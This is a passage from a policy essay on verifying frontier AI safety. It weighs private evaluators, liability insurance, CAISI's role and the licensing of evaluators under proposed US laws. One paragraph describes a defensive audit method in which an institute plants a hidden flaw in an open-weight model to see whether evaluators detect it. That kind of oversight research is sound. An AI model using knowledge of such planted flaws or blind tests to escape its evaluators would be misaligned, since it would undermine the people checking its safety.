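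Private verifiers do have the advantage that the White House cannot replace their directors or tell their staff to stop publishing, as it reportedly told CAISI to do. A country is better protected with both government and private testers than with only one kind, as long as the government cannot silence the private ones by threatening their licenses.

An AI Frontiers article proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier that does so may lose only a client. Insurers would therefore have reason to judge risks accurately and to charge careless developers more. A post from the Institute for Law & AI makes a related argument about fire insurance. A company that insures a whole street takes into account how fireproofing one house protects the others, which the homeowner ignores. An insurer that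 covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

Like the institutes, insurers struggle to get information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* found that insurers of companies that use AI cannot see which models those companies run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. According to Tech Policy Press, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

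Insurance is also weakest against the catastrophes that most of these laws address. An insurer that pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $50 billion of damage, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. It also has little reason to publish what it learns about a customer. Compulsory insurance could still give insurers a reason to buy honest evaluations, but they would need evaluators to carry them out.

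### What would be left for the institutes

Testing that relies on classified information would remain government work, although contractors with security clearance could do some of it. An institute could also write the standards. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that under the Obernolte-Trahan proposal, CAISI would decide with other agencies and outside experts how much risk is acceptable. Kalkar and colleagues report that under the FRONTIER Act, CAISI develops evaluation frameworks and standards, while the Commerce Department licenses the IVOs.

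An institute that licensed private evaluators might have to give up testing models itself. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the licensing body should not conduct evaluations, because it would be judging its own competitors. But officials who never test models would lose the practical knowledge they need to recognize a bad test. They would learn about new models mainly from the evaluators they license and from the developers, who would also be the evaluators' main source of information. A team that reports to the licensing body and tests models without competing for the evaluators' work might preserve that knowledge with less conflict of interest.

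The licensing body could check evaluators much as the American accounting regulator checks auditors, by reviewing a random sample of their work along with the most important cases and those that prompt credible complaints. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where examiners can receive test cases without knowing they are tests. An institute could prepare such a case without any developer's help by planting a hidden flaw in an open-weight model, then check whether the evaluator finds it. However, an evaluator that finds the flaw might still miss one in a more capable closed model.

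A licensing body could also face political pressure. The Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. If CAISI licensed evaluators, officials could threaten the license of one that embarrassed a favored company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving this job to a nonprofit, with the government approving its standards. That would shield evaluators somewhat from political pressure, though the nonprofit would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

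A licensing body could check without developers' help whether evaluators had followed their plans, disclosed their shareholdings and reported their findings. To check whether evaluators had missed a danger in a closed model, it would need someone to retest the model, and CAISI can do that only if the developer agrees.
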